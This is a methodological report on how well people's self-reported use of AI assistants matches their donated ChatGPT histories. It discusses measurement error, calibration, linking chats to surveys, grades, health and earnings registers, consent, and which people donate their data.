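*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology. Voncken recruited people through a company intranet and his own Instagram account, and received 93 usable survey responses and 24 ChatGPT exports. He compared the answers of 24 survey respondents with the 24 donated histories, without linking anyone's answers to a history. Activity on a typical day and minutes per session were similar in the two groups, but the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained.

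Voncken avoided linking survey answers to chat logs to protect donors' privacy, so his comparison cannot show whether individuals report their use correctly. Suppose Marta says she sends 5 messages a day but sends 15, while Jonas says he sends 15 but sends 5. The reported and logged averages are both 10, and the full distributions match, but each person is wrong by 10 messages a day. A study that used their answers to compare heavy and light users would put both of them in the wrong group.

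The sample is also too small to establish that the averages agree. With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 0.57 standard deviations on either side of the estimated difference, so the comparison could miss respondents overstating their use by half a standard deviation.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied expected use instead of remembered use. They wrote 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. One group of participants said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI. People in a separate group each completed four tasks and could use a chatbot.

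| Tasks | Would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. They measured preferences and use in separate groups so that nobody would feel bound by a preference they had just stated. As they acknowledge, this means they can't identify anyone who misjudged her own behaviour. They also asked for a preference rather than a forecast. Someone might prefer to do a sum herself and still use the chatbot in front of her to finish a paid task. The experiment shows that stated preferences are a poor substitute for observed use, but it provides little evidence about how well people remember their past use.

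In a second experiment, more directly relevant to surveys about productivity, participants expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, which was not significantly different from zero. They estimated the time needed to work alone fairly accurately but underestimated the time needed with AI by about half. Experience with AI did not correct the error. In a third experiment, people assigned to do two tasks with AI were afterwards less likely to agree that working alone was faster. All the tasks took less than five minutes to do alone, so people may judge the savings on a day's programming better or worse. Still, these results are a reason to be cautious about figures such as the seven hours a week that scientists told Google they saved.

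### What people use an assistant for

Surveys and logs can differ on what people use AI assistants for, even when people remember their use perfectly. In Karnam and colleagues' survey of their 300 donors, the most common purpose was learning and education, reported by 71%. That is a share of people, whereas logs usually give a share of messages. A donor who studies with ChatGPT on Sundays and writes code with it all week could be among the 71% even though few of her messages are about learning.

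In Voncken's study, the histories covered a median of four kinds of task, while survey respondents named a median of two. Coding and translation were much more common in the histories. Paragraph-long prompts were 54 percentage points more common in respondents' descriptions of their typical prompts than in the histories, while one-line prompts were 42 points more common in the histories. A plausible explanation is that people remember the prompts that took effort. A user may recall the paragraph about her marriage that opened a chat and forget the "shorter, please" that followed. But the histories covered donors' whole period of use, which gave rare tasks more time to appear. Donors may also have been more technical than survey respondents.

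#### Comparing donors with their own histories

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues compared each donor's self-report with her own chat history. They wanted to know how often people leave personal judgements to AI, so they divided personal requests into eight kinds:

| Task | User leaves the judgement to AI | User keeps the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Explain what her text means | Suggest several ways to read her text |
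| Judging behaviour | Tell me whether I was unreasonable | Set out different perspectives |
| Choosing what to do | Decide for me | List possible approaches |
| Writing | Write the message | Improve my draft |

Before uploading their chats, 52 donors indicated which of eight purposes they had used AI for in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. A classifier then labelled their 140,834 messages, most of which did not fit any of the eight.

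Only 12 of the 52 donors (23%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 36%) correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Picking one of the eight kinds at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Across all donors, asking AI to decide ranked fourth in the self-reports but first in the histories. Asking for different perspectives ranked second in the self-reports and second to last in the histories.

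Errors in donors' self-reports made them look more independent than their histories did. When donors ranked a type of request that kept the judgement with them among their top three, it was among the three least frequent in their history 40% of the time. For requests that left the judgement to AI, this happened 12% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues received only the labels, but they do not say where the classifier processed the text, which leaves the donors' privacy uncertain. Google normally runs their main classifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its own servers, so the messages probably left the donors' computers. A second classifier, which sorted messages by topic, also read surrounding messages and the assistant's replies.

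### Why a mismatch may not be the donor's mistake

In this study, at least four things other than faulty memory could have caused self-reported use to differ from the chat history, so the history is not necessarily the more accurate of the two.

The classifier is the first possible source of error. It agreed with each of two human labellers fairly well (kappa 0.65 and 0.71), about as well as they agreed with each other. But a few errors can change which kind of request appears most common. Suppose 22 of Marta's 40 requests for advice ask for options and 18 ask for a decision. If the classifier mistakes 5 of the 22 for requests for a decision and 2 of the 18 for requests for options, it will count 19 requests for options and 21 for a decision. The study would then record Marta's correct answer, that she asks for options more often, as wrong, even though the classifier labelled 33 of the 40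 requests correctly.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The survey option corresponding to "different perspectives" was getting more information to make a judgement, which many people could truthfully tick after asking ChatGPT about side effects or tenancy law. The classifier required users to ask for considerations or viewpoints on a judgement, and purely factual questions fell outside all eight kinds. This mismatch could explain much of the drop from second place to second to last. It could also explain some of the overall pattern, because requests for perspectives were rare in the histories, so anyone who ranked them highly would appear to overstate their independence.

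The survey answers and the donated chats may also have covered different periods. Donors answered about the past six months, but their messages dated from December 2022 to August 2026, and Cheng and colleagues do not report limiting the comparison to the same six months. Only 17% of the messages came from the last three months. Finally, the survey asked about AI in general, while donors uploaded chats from ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who discusses her relationship problems with Gemini could report her AI use accurately and still appear wrong, because the donated chats would not include those conversations.

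These problems probably don't explain the whole mismatch. In written comments, 35 of the 52 donors expressed surprise at their results, and one had not realised that she asked AI what to think or do "66% of the time". The study gives fairly good evidence that people struggle to rank the ways they use AI. The evidence that they understate how often they let AI decide is weaker, because it depends more on the wording of the categories.

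#### Asking questions that a log can check

Different wording can also create false differences between groups. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, collected 98 records from eleven teams. Ten teams used the same form, but the eleventh team's form described the frequency levels in different words, so a difference between that team and the others might reflect the form. The interviewer also worked for the organisation, so employees may have given the answers they thought their employer wanted. The study had no logs to check either possibility.

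A team that plans to compare survey answers with exports should name one service, choose a fixed period and ask for something countable. For example, it could ask Marta on how many of the past seven days she sent ChatGPT a message, then count the days with messages from her in her export. It should ask about other assistants separately, as Sehgal and colleagues did, and check whether answers and exports differ less among people who use only the donated account.

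### How use has changed

To report a change, people have to remember their earlier use as well as judge their present use. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' dependence on AI, asked participants how their use had changed, how often they used chatbots and how long each session lasted. Those who considered themselves dependent reported using chatbots several times a day. But people who feel dependent may overstate their use. Parry and colleagues found that scales of problematic phone and media use had a correlation of only 0.25 with logged use.

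Researchers can avoid relying on distant memories by asking about current use in each survey and subtracting the earlier answer from the later one. The difference contains the errors from both answers, which weakens any association with changes in loneliness. People may also report the change they think researchers want, which is one possible reason why self-reports and ChatGPT metadata differed in the Stanford deactivation experiment.

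Cheng and colleagues suggest that people fail to notice their growing reliance on AI because it happens slowly. In the donated histories, the share of personal requests that left the judgement to AI rose over time. However, the first three-month period contained only 82 messages from three donors, while the last contained 23,714 from all 52, so some of the apparent change may come from which donors had started using AI by each date. As a share of all messages, requests that left the judgement to AI rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

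The donors' surprise doesn't show how wrong they were about the change either, since the researchers do not report asking for an estimate before showing them the charts. In a better test, donors would first say whether they now ask for decisions more often, less often or about as often as a year ago. The researchers would then compare each answer with that donor's own history from two fixed periods, such as this September and last September.

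### What only the donor can report

Logs record what people do, but many questions about the effects of assistants concern how people feel about it. Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,590 TikTok users about signs of addiction, such as distress when they could not use the app, and classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted. They then analysed data donated by 107 of the participants. Those classed as highly likely to be addicted watched for longer and returned to the app more often through the day. But a model trained to identify this group from usage alone did only moderately well, with an F1 score of at least 0.55. Addiction is defined by harm, which may differ greatly between people who watch for the same amount of time.

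The text of a chat also often leaves the writer's intention unclear. If Marta writes "I feel awful tonight", she may want advice, sympathy or just to express the feeling. Cheng and colleagues left such messages out of their eight kinds because they could not tell from the prompt alone what the writer wanted. The survey gave them information about motives that the labels could not. 81% of donors said they took personal questions to AI because it was available when they needed it, and 58% because it felt less judgemental than a person.

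*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure skill with AI, argues that self-reports remain useful for subjective matters such as confidence, but that confident people may not be skilled. Self-reports of use have a similar limit. If Marta says "I rely on ChatGPT too much", that is good evidence of how she feels about her use, but it doesn't reliably show how many messages she sends.

### Correcting a large survey with a small group of donors

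A team that can't collect chat histories from everyone in a survey can collect them from some participants. It uses these donors to learn how reported use relates to logged use, then uses that relationship to estimate logged use for the whole sample. Statisticians call this regression calibration.

Suppose 5,000 people estimate how many messages they send ChatGPT each day, and 400 of them donate their histories. Among the donors, this line best predicts logged use:

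logged messages per day = 2 + 0.4 × reported messages per day

Someone who reports 5 messages a day gets an estimate of 4, and someone who reports 20 gets an estimate of 10. People whose reports differ by 15 messages therefore differ by only 6 on average. If the survey's average report is 12 messages, the corrected average is 6.8.

Suppose that across all 5,000 people, loneliness is 0.004 points higher for each additional reported message. Each additional reported message corresponds to 0.4 of a logged message, so the corrected association is 0.004 ÷ 0.4 = 0.010 points per logged message. This is still an association, affected by the same confounders as the original figure.

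The correction is more precise with more donors. If the correlation between reported and logged use is 0.38, as in the studies of phones and social media, 400 donors would give the 0.4 used in the correction a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.50. The corrected association could then be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.013, even if the team knew the uncorrected association of 0.004 exactly. With 50 donors, the range would be 0.006 to 0.032.

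The method also assumes that donors and non-donors misreport their use in the same way. That may be false. In Zhang and colleagues' first Character.AI study, people who donated their chats were more willing to disclose personal matters to the chatbot than those who declined. People who guard their privacy might also understate their use in a survey, and the donors' data would not reveal this.

Another assumption is that the errors are unrelated to loneliness. Suppose lonely people report three more messages a day than other people who send the same number. Reported use would then be associated with loneliness even if actual use was not, and dividing by 0.4 would make the false association two and a half times as large. The team can check whether lonelier donors misreport differently. If they do, the team can use multiple imputation, which treats the non-donors' logged use as missing data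 and estimates it from their loneliness scores as well as their reports.

Finally, gaps in the histories make the correction less accurate. If the histories cover only ChatGPT but the survey asks about all assistants, the team will turn reports of total AI use into estimates of ChatGPT use. Someone who mainly uses Claude would seem to have overreported their use.

### How seeing the data can change what donors do

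Just after viewing charts of their own use, 19 of the 52 donors in Cheng and colleagues' study said they wanted to rely less on AI for personal judgements. Most of them wanted to change how they made decisions, for instance by trusting their instincts more, and three wanted to change how they wrote prompts. Seven of the 52 said they wanted to use AI more. The researchers did not test whether anyone's use changed afterwards.

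Even if donors' use stays the same, the charts can distort a comparison between self-reports and logs. Donors who have seen their message counts can repeat them in the next survey, so their answers will look more accurate than those of people who haven't. In the example above, suppose the 0.4 rises to 0.8 among donors who have seen their charts. If the team applied that figure to everyone else's answers, it would estimate the association as 0.005 instead of 0.010. The team should collect self-reports even before donors request their exports, because looking through old chats can also refresh their memory.

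To measure the effect of the charts, a team could show them to a random half of its donors immediately and to the rest after the final survey, then collect a second export from everyone. If requests for decisions fell more among the donors who saw the charts first, the charts probably changed how those donors used the assistant. The first export is a baseline that the study has hardly influenced, because donors wrote most of those messages before they were invited to take part.

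## Linking histories to surveys, other records and government registers

Marta's chat history reaches the research team through the upload page, and her loneliness scores come from the panel company. Linkage puts the two in the same row of a table. If linkage matches the wrong records, the team will compare Marta's chats with someone else's loneliness scores, and the error won't be visible in the table.

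### Joining chats to survey answers

A study code is usually enough to link chats to a survey. The panel company draws a random code for Marta, say 4417, and builds it into her personal links to the questionnaire and the upload page, so she doesn't have to type it and risk an error. The company keeps the list that connects 4417 with her name, and the team receives only files labelled 4417. Zhao and colleagues, who built CANDOR, also keep research IDs apart from identifying details. Each study should use a new code, so that nobody can use it to combine Marta's chats with answers she gave to another project.

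A donated file can have the correct code but come from the wrong account, for example if Marta's son is signed in to ChatGPT on the family laptop. The exports that Karnam and colleagues describe include the user's name, phone number and email address. The team doesn't need to store these, but a program on the laptop could compare the email address with the one on Marta's invitation and send only the result, "same" or "different". Many people have two addresses, so the team should ask about a difference before rejecting a file.

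### Studies with no way back to the donor

Some teams deliberately keep no code linking a chat history to its donor. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* collected students' email addresses only to pay them and stored the addresses apart from the chats. After paying, the researchers replaced each address with a one-way hash, a string of characters calculated from the address that nobody can directly convert back. They told students they could withdraw at any time, but once a student had donated a history, nobody could find it to delete it.

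*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a trial in which nine employees of a private company used an AI companion for about a month while researchers logged their conversations. The employees then filled in an anonymous questionnaire, so the researchers could not connect anyone's opinion of the companion with how that person had used it. Anonymity was reasonable because the researchers were the participants' colleagues, but it left the researchers with only separate averages for the nine employees' use and opinions.

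A team without a code also can't ask a donor about a gap in her history or add her medical records later. A team can remove names and still keep a code. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella removed names before the upload but could still join each conversation's labels to the donor's age, gender and country, and they promised donors that they could withdraw. A team that eventually wants anonymity can destroy the list of codes after the last linkage.

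### Joining chats to a register

A government register contains no study codes, so the team and the register's owner must match people using other information that both hold. A national identity number is best, because it is unique and rarely changes. But the team should not send a file that contains both identity numbers and chats.

One solution is a keyed hash, which is calculated from both the identity number and a secret key. An ordinary hash gives little protection because anyone can calculate the hash of every possible ten-digit number and look up the ones in the file, but doing this with a keyed hash requires the key. The team's data manager and the register's owner hash their identity numbers with the same key, delete the numbers and join the two files on the hashes, without ever giving the analysts the key.

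Hashing works badly with names. "Weber" and "Webber" produce completely different strings, so a program can't tell that the originals were nearly the same. Where the team has only names and addresses, a trusted third party, such as a linkage unit in a statistics office, can compare them directly:

1. The person who holds the team's list of names sends the unit Marta's name, birth date and address with a new code, R-071, but none of her chats or answers.
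2. The unit finds her in the prescription register, removes her name and puts her prescriptions in a secure analysis room under R-071.
3. The team puts her monthly totals of messages and advice requests in the same room, also under R-071.
4. Analysts join the two files there.

The linkage unit knows who Marta is but never sees what she typed. The analysts see her AI assistant use and her prescriptions without her name, but the combined files make her easier to recognise than either file alone.

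### False matches and missed matches

Suppose the linkage unit searches the register for 500 donors by name, birth date and postcode, and all 500 are in it. The unit returns records for 460 donors, of which 450 are correct and 10 belong to other people with similar details. It returns no record for the other 40 donors.

The 10 false matches link donors' chats to strangers' records. If heavy users' earnings grew by 3 percentage points more than light users', and the strangers' earnings are unrelated to the donors' use, the team would find a difference of about 3 × 450 ÷ 460 = 2.9 points, slightly less than the true difference.

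The 40 missed matches can do more damage because they are seldom random. Suppose 100 of the 500 donors moved or changed their name last year, and 30 of the missing 40 are among them. The unit has then lost 30% of those donors but only 2.5% of the rest. If Marta went back to her maiden name after her separation, she may well be missing from a study of loneliness and separation.

The unit can accept near matches to recover some of these people. It might then return 490 records, 465 of them correct and 25 false, which would shrink the difference in earnings to about 2.8 points. That trade-off is probably worth accepting when the missing donors are as unusual as they are here. Comparing a fact that appears in both files, such as year of birth, will expose some of the false matches.

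Some registers list only events, such as hospital admissions. If the unit can't find Marta in a hospital register, she may never have been admitted, or the match may have failed. Treating both cases as "no admission" would record some hospital patients as never admitted. The unit should therefore first find each donor in a population register, which lists everyone, and search the hospital register only for donors it has found there.

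### Joining ChatGPT histories to records of paid work

In the most detailed published linkage of donated ChatGPT histories to another set of records, Sehgal and colleagues examined how often people on Prolific use an AI assistant to help with the studies they are paid to complete. They recruited donors in two stages.

Of the 2,884 Prolific users who met the earlier project's entry requirements in winter 2026, 767 completed it and donated their ChatGPT histories. Between 23 July and 23 August 2026, the researchers invited these 767 to upload a second file, which Prolific provides to its workers, listing every study they have started. They received 425 files. After they excluded people with no usable submissions, 408 remained, or 14% of the original 2,884.

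The 425 workers who uploaded the second file and the 342 who did not had sent ChatGPT the same median number of prompts, 1.18 a day. The researchers could compare them because they already had both groups' chat histories. They could not make this comparison for the much larger loss at the first stage, when nearly three-quarters of eligible people did not donate.

#### Matching by time

A coded identifier linked each worker's two files. No shared code linked individual ChatGPT messages to individual studies, so the researchers matched them by time. A study counted as overlapping with ChatGPT use if the worker sent at least one prompt between starting and finishing it. For example, if a worker started a study at 14:02 and finished at 14:19, a prompt sent at 14:07 overlapped with it, but prompts sent at 13:58 and 14:25 did not.

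Sehgal and colleagues counted only submissions that fell within the period covered by the worker's ChatGPT history and took two hours or less, since a worker who leaves a study open all day will probably send an unrelated message in the meantime. That left 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, about 1,750 per worker. Only 12,564 submissions (1.76%) overlapped with a prompt.

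An overlap could still be a coincidence, because people also use ChatGPT for unrelated things while they fill in questionnaires. The researchers therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. They gave it the title of each overlapping study, the messages sent during the study and up to four earlier messages from each conversation. The model identified such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%).

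To check the classifier, the lead author labelled 100 overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with it on 88, a kappa of 0.76. The true figure would be closer to 0.8% if all 12 disagreements were false alarms by the classifier, and about 1.2% if all 12 were cases it had missed, so the conclusion that help was rare holds in either case. But because only one person labelled the submissions, the check could not measure how often two people would have agreed. It also could not detect help that the time rule had already excluded.

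A worker could, for example, have deleted a chat or asked another assistant. Of the 408 workers, 312 (76.5%) said they used some other AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those histories. If the other services had helped with an equal number of other submissions, the total would be 2%. The 1% is therefore a good estimate of the ChatGPT help visible in these workers' histories, but it may understate the help they got from all AI services.

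#### What the linked records showed

The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions accounted for 64% of the total, and without them the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers, such as ratings or choices from a list, which Prolific's AI detector does not check.

The work records also showed whether workers were paid. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Sehgal and colleagues found 61 assisted submissions in which the visible instructions clearly banned AI. Researchers had approved all 60 of those that had reached a payment decision. These findings required linking the chats, which contain the prompts, to the work records, which contain the payments.

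#### What the donors knew

The invitation to upload the work records did not mention that recipients had been chosen because they had already donated ChatGPT histories, and the consent form did not name those histories. The University of Pennsylvania's ethics board approved this.

The vague wording probably made the results more accurate. Workers had donated their chats months before anyone asked for their work records, so they had little reason to remove evidence that ChatGPT had helped them, and those with something to hide had no clear warning to stay away. But a worker who had used ChatGPT on a study that banned it might have refused if she had understood that the researchers would compare her chats with her work records. If the researchers had described the link after the upload and let people remove their data before the analysis, they would have kept most of the accuracy and given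 donors a real choice.

### Why 11% and 68% cannot be compared directly

Sehgal and colleagues also asked a separate sample of Prolific workers about AI help. Of the 504 people they asked directly, 11.3% said they had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. In the donated histories, 68.4% of workers had done so. Because the two figures come from different people, the gap does not show that five out of six users lied or forgot.

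The researchers did not screen the survey sample for AI use. In a follow-up with 500 of its members, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly, while all donors had to be weekly users. The survey sample was also older and had a much larger share of British participants. But weekly use alone cannot explain the gap. Even if everyone who had ever used AI on a study was a weekly user, 11.3% of the sample would be only about 18% of the weekly users.

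The number of submissions also matters. Donors made about 1,750 each, and a single assisted submission in three years was enough for a donor to be counted. Only 13.5% of donors had help with at least 2% of their submissions. A worker who once asked ChatGPT what a word meant may honestly say no when asked two years later whether they had help.

False alarms may also inflate the 68%, because they add up across a worker's overlaps as they do across a long conversation. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of unassisted overlaps, a worker with 30 of them would have a 60% chance of being counted as having had help. The researchers tested the classifier on submissions, not on workers, so the 1% figure is more trustworthy than the 68%.

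They did look for deliberate concealment in the survey. Another 1,996 people each saw two lists of statements and reported how many were true of them, without saying which. The researchers randomly placed the statement about AI on one of the lists and estimated how many people it applied to from how much it raised the average count. The estimate was 14.2%, not significantly more than the 11.3% who had admitted it openly. Embarrassment therefore seems to explain little of the gap, though the list estimate is imprecise. A more direct test would have been to ask the 408 donors the same question before collecting their work records, and compare each person's answer with their history.

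### Grades

No published study appears to have joined donated assistant histories to grades, health records or government registers. Brief searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web in October 2026 found none, although such a study may be described in other terms or still be in progress.

Grades would be the easiest records to link first. A university holds them for every term, including those before a student first used ChatGPT, and identifies each student by a number. The closest existing study is *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, but its donors were anonymous, so nobody can link their grades now.

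In the United States, a university generally needs a student's signed consent before it gives her grades to researchers, and the consent has to name the records, the purpose and the recipient. The registrar should send the grades to the research team under a code, and the team should send no chats back, so that nobody who could discipline a student sees a chat in which she asked for a finished essay. The team also has to compare students within the same course. Otherwise, if many ChatGPT users take an easy course, their high grades will look like a benefit of ChatGPT.

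### Health records

Researchers have linked donated social media histories to medical records for more than a decade. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* linked the Facebook posts of consenting patients at the University of Pennsylvania to their electronic medical records. Of the 1,772 patients who had shared Facebook data by October 2015, only 999 had written at least 500 words, the minimum for the analysis. Some ChatGPT users whose histories are successfully linked will also have too little text to analyse.

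Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, linked patients' Facebook archives to their hospital admission dates. Staff approached patients aged 15 to 35 at their clinics, mostly at Northwell Health in New York, and collected each archive in a single visit. The researchers could analyse 51 of the 110 people who consented. Of the rest, 37 had not been hospitalised for a relapse, 14 had missing dates, three had never been in hospital and five had unusable archives. A linked study can therefore have far fewer usable cases than donors.

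The researchers labelled the month before each relapse admission as a period of relapse and other months as periods of relative health. They trained a model on healthy months and tested whether it could recognise unusual ones. It correctly identified 71% of the relapse months but only 38% of the healthy ones. At those rates, it gave about 80 warnings across the 49 relapse months and 72 healthy months in the test, and 35 of them were right. Warnings were therefore right 44% of the time, but 40% of the test months were relapse months anyway, so a warning added very little information.

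The medical records helped explain the errors. For 20 of the 45 healthy months that the model had wrongly flagged, the notes contained enough detail to judge the patient's state, and in 18 of those the patient had psychotic symptoms. People may be admitted to hospital long after they fall ill. But Birnbaum and colleagues read the notes only for months the model got wrong. Symptoms may have been just as common in months it correctly labelled as healthy, so the 18 cases don't prove that the model had detected illness.

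Records from a single hospital can also be incomplete, as Birnbaum and colleagues acknowledge. *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data* used records that researchers collected at the time of consent from Zucker Hillside Hospital, where all the patients had received care. Researchers would have to check the records again to find later admissions, and care received elsewhere might never appear. A national register usually includes care received elsewhere, but researchers would still have to check it again for later admissions.

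Two projects more closely resemble a study of chatbots. Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness*, used Facebook data from 223 people, going back up to 18 months before a first admission. The review *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* describes another study, in which patients exported their Google searches through Takeout, which also exports Gemini chats. The researchers analysed 32,733 searches, and their best models distinguished relapse months from others moderately well (area under the curve of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

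All these projects tested whether online behaviour could reveal an illness, not whether it had caused one. They show that patients will agree to such a link and that hospitals can supply the dates. To estimate an effect of ChatGPT, a team would still need one of the comparisons discussed earlier.

### Earnings

The best evidence on AI use and pay comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and late 2024. Statistics Denmark drew the sample from its registers instead of recruiting volunteers, and wrote to people's official digital mailboxes. Every respondent therefore already had a register entry, and the researchers did not have to match people by name. The researchers invited 115,000 workers to each round and received about 25,000 complete answers.

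The registers contain monthly earnings, hours and occupations since 2008. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), based on 18,000 Danish workers, found that ChatGPT users already earned slightly more than non-users before the release. Without data from the earlier months, that difference would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

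Two years after the release, average earnings and hours had not changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and of people who reported large gains in productivity. But users were more likely to have changed occupations, and those who did saw their earnings grow faster. As a check, the researchers used only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which depend less on each worker's ambitions, and reached the same conclusion about earnings.

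The survey's measure of use is the weak part of the data. A donated history would show when a worker started using ChatGPT, how much she used it each month and for which tasks. But a typical donation study is too small to estimate differences in earnings precisely. Suppose two-year changes in earnings have a standard deviation of 25%. With 250 heavy and 250 light users, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 4.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 1,200 people in each group. Asking the respondents of a register-based survey for their histories would make more sense, since it would be enough for 10% of 25,000 respondents to donate.

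### How OpenAI linked chats to jobs and education

OpenAI has linked usage to employment data without asking users for either. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), the OpenAI and university economists who studied 1.5 million conversations, did this for about 130,000 users of personal ChatGPT accounts. An outside company had gathered the users' occupations, employers and degrees from public sources.

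The researchers linked the two sets of records in a "data clean room", a computing service in which neither side can view or copy the other's records. Researchers write a program that runs on both sets and returns only totals. Each query that used the employment data needed approval from a committee of six of the paper's authors, and then from the outside company. No result could describe fewer than 100 users, so if the data included only 99 anesthesiologists, they would be counted in a broader group. The company deleted its data when the study ended.

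These rules protected users well from curious researchers, but the paper's account of its data doesn't mention asking users for permission to match their chats with their careers. The researchers did exclude anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. The sample was also limited to people the company could find public information about, who may have more prominent careers than the average user.

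OpenAI has since relied on occupations that users enter themselves. For *Work at the Frontier*, its economists took these from ChatGPT Business account information and joined them to messages from the same people's individual accounts. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports that they analysed more than 800,000 messages and found that 16.8% of work-related ones concerned tasks associated with another occupation. Like the clean-room study, this shows who uses ChatGPT for what, but neither study tracked anyone's earnings over time, data that a register would add.

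### Approvals and delays

An independent team needs consent from its donors for each set of records, approval from an ethics board and agreement from whoever owns the records. The four main examples differ greatly in how many of these permissions they needed and how long it took to get them.

| Study | Records joined | Approvals | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT histories and Prolific work records | One university ethics board | Chats in winter 2026, work records that July and August |
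| Birnbaum and colleagues | Facebook archives and hospital dates | Ethics boards at Northwell and the other sites, and guardians' consent for minors | Recruitment from March 2016 to December 2018 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Surveys and Danish registers | Partnership with Statistics Denmark | Outcomes to December 2024, this version published in March 2026 |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages and employment data | Harvard's ethics board, plus two approvals per query | Messages to July 2025, paper published that September |

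Prolific's records came quickly because the workers fetched them themselves. Other donors could do the same with a university transcript, a list of prescriptions or a tax statement. The team then avoids the matching problem and negotiations with a records office. But it depends on donors completing another task and on nobody altering the file. Of the donors Sehgal recontacted, 45% did not complete the further task.

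Official registers may also become available at different times. Danish data on jobs and pay are updated continuously, but Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not study whether chatbots had raised firms' revenue. Statistics Denmark's *Data fra andre kilder* lists a national student survey that researchers can use alongside the agency's registers, but only for certain years.

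In *Microdata.no*, Schnelle, Gløersen and Sjøberg describe a Norwegian service that lets approved institutions analyse register data immediately, because it returns only anonymised results. They also present an extension for combining data from several owners. Researchers might one day add measures from donated chats to such a system, but they would first have to satisfy the operators that donors had agreed and that the files contained no names.

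These delays affect what the team promises donors. If Marta uploads her chats in autumn 2026 and her prescription records for 2027 only become available in late 2028, a promise to destroy the code list after a year would make the linkage impossible. The team can delete the text of her chats on schedule and keep only her monthly totals and the code list until the records arrive, if she agreed to this when she donated.

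## Who donates, and how to correct for it

Marta uploaded her chat history, but most of the panel members who received the same invitation probably did not. If donors are lonelier than non-donors, or use ChatGPT differently, this selection into donation can bias the study's results. The team can correct for some of the bias if it knows something about the people who didn't donate.

### Where people drop out

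The total error framework of Boeschoten and colleagues has a name for the loss at each step. If Marta's team wants to study all adults who use ChatGPT every week, the steps look like this:

- Some of these adults had no chance of being on the panel (coverage error).
- The members the team selects may not represent the panel (sampling error).
- Some of those it invites ignore the survey, or answer it but refuse to donate (nonresponse error).
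- Some agree to donate but never get through the export and upload (compliance error).
- Some open their file, see what it contains and decide to send only part of it or nothing (consent error).

Even after someone donates, her history can be too short to analyse or impossible to link to her survey answers. Reminders and clearer instructions reduce compliance error, but they don't help when someone has read her file and decided not to donate it. The team should therefore record the step at which each person stopped.

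In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) counted people at most of these steps. They surveyed members of a German online panel who used Facebook at least several times a month. At the end of the survey, they offered an extra €2 for a five-minute task that required a computer, without saying what it was. People who continued learned that the researchers wanted two files from their Facebook accounts, covering the past three months. One listed when they had used their accounts, and the other listed topics Facebook had inferred would interest them.

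| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the end of the survey | 1,092 | | 100% |
| Continued to the task | 913 | 84% | 84% |
| Said they were willing to donate | 725 | 79% | 66% |
| Sent at least one file that could be linked | 345 | 48% | 32% |

According to the paper's counts, nearly half of the people willing to donate managed to do so, and they made up about a third of everyone who completed the survey. The abstract suggests that only about a third of the willing people succeeded, and Zhao and colleagues, who built CANDOR, repeat that figure.

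Privacy concerns made some people unwilling to donate, and technical problems stopped others who were willing. Of the 140 people who explained why they were unwilling, 24% cited privacy and 20% feared misuse of the data. Of the 41 who explained why they hadn't managed to donate, 83% described a technical problem. Participants also had to add a four-character code to each file name by hand, and some forgot. The researchers used upload times to identify many of these files, but they could not link 38 of the 722 files they received.

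A study of chats would probably face larger losses than these. Every panel member had already let the researchers install a tracker on at least one device, and the two files contained no private messages. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can't get enough data*, report that when the request comes at the end of a survey, typically no more than 25% of respondents donate. An alternative they describe is to present the study as a data donation from the start. That may raise the share of participants who donate, but people who dislike the idea can then leave before answering any questions, so the team will know nothing about them.

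### Who is willing and who finishes

In the German study, women were 7 percentage points less likely than men to be willing to donate. People who trusted university researchers were more willing to donate, and more likely to succeed once they had agreed. Each extra point on an 11-point trust scale was associated with a 2 percentage point higher chance of success.

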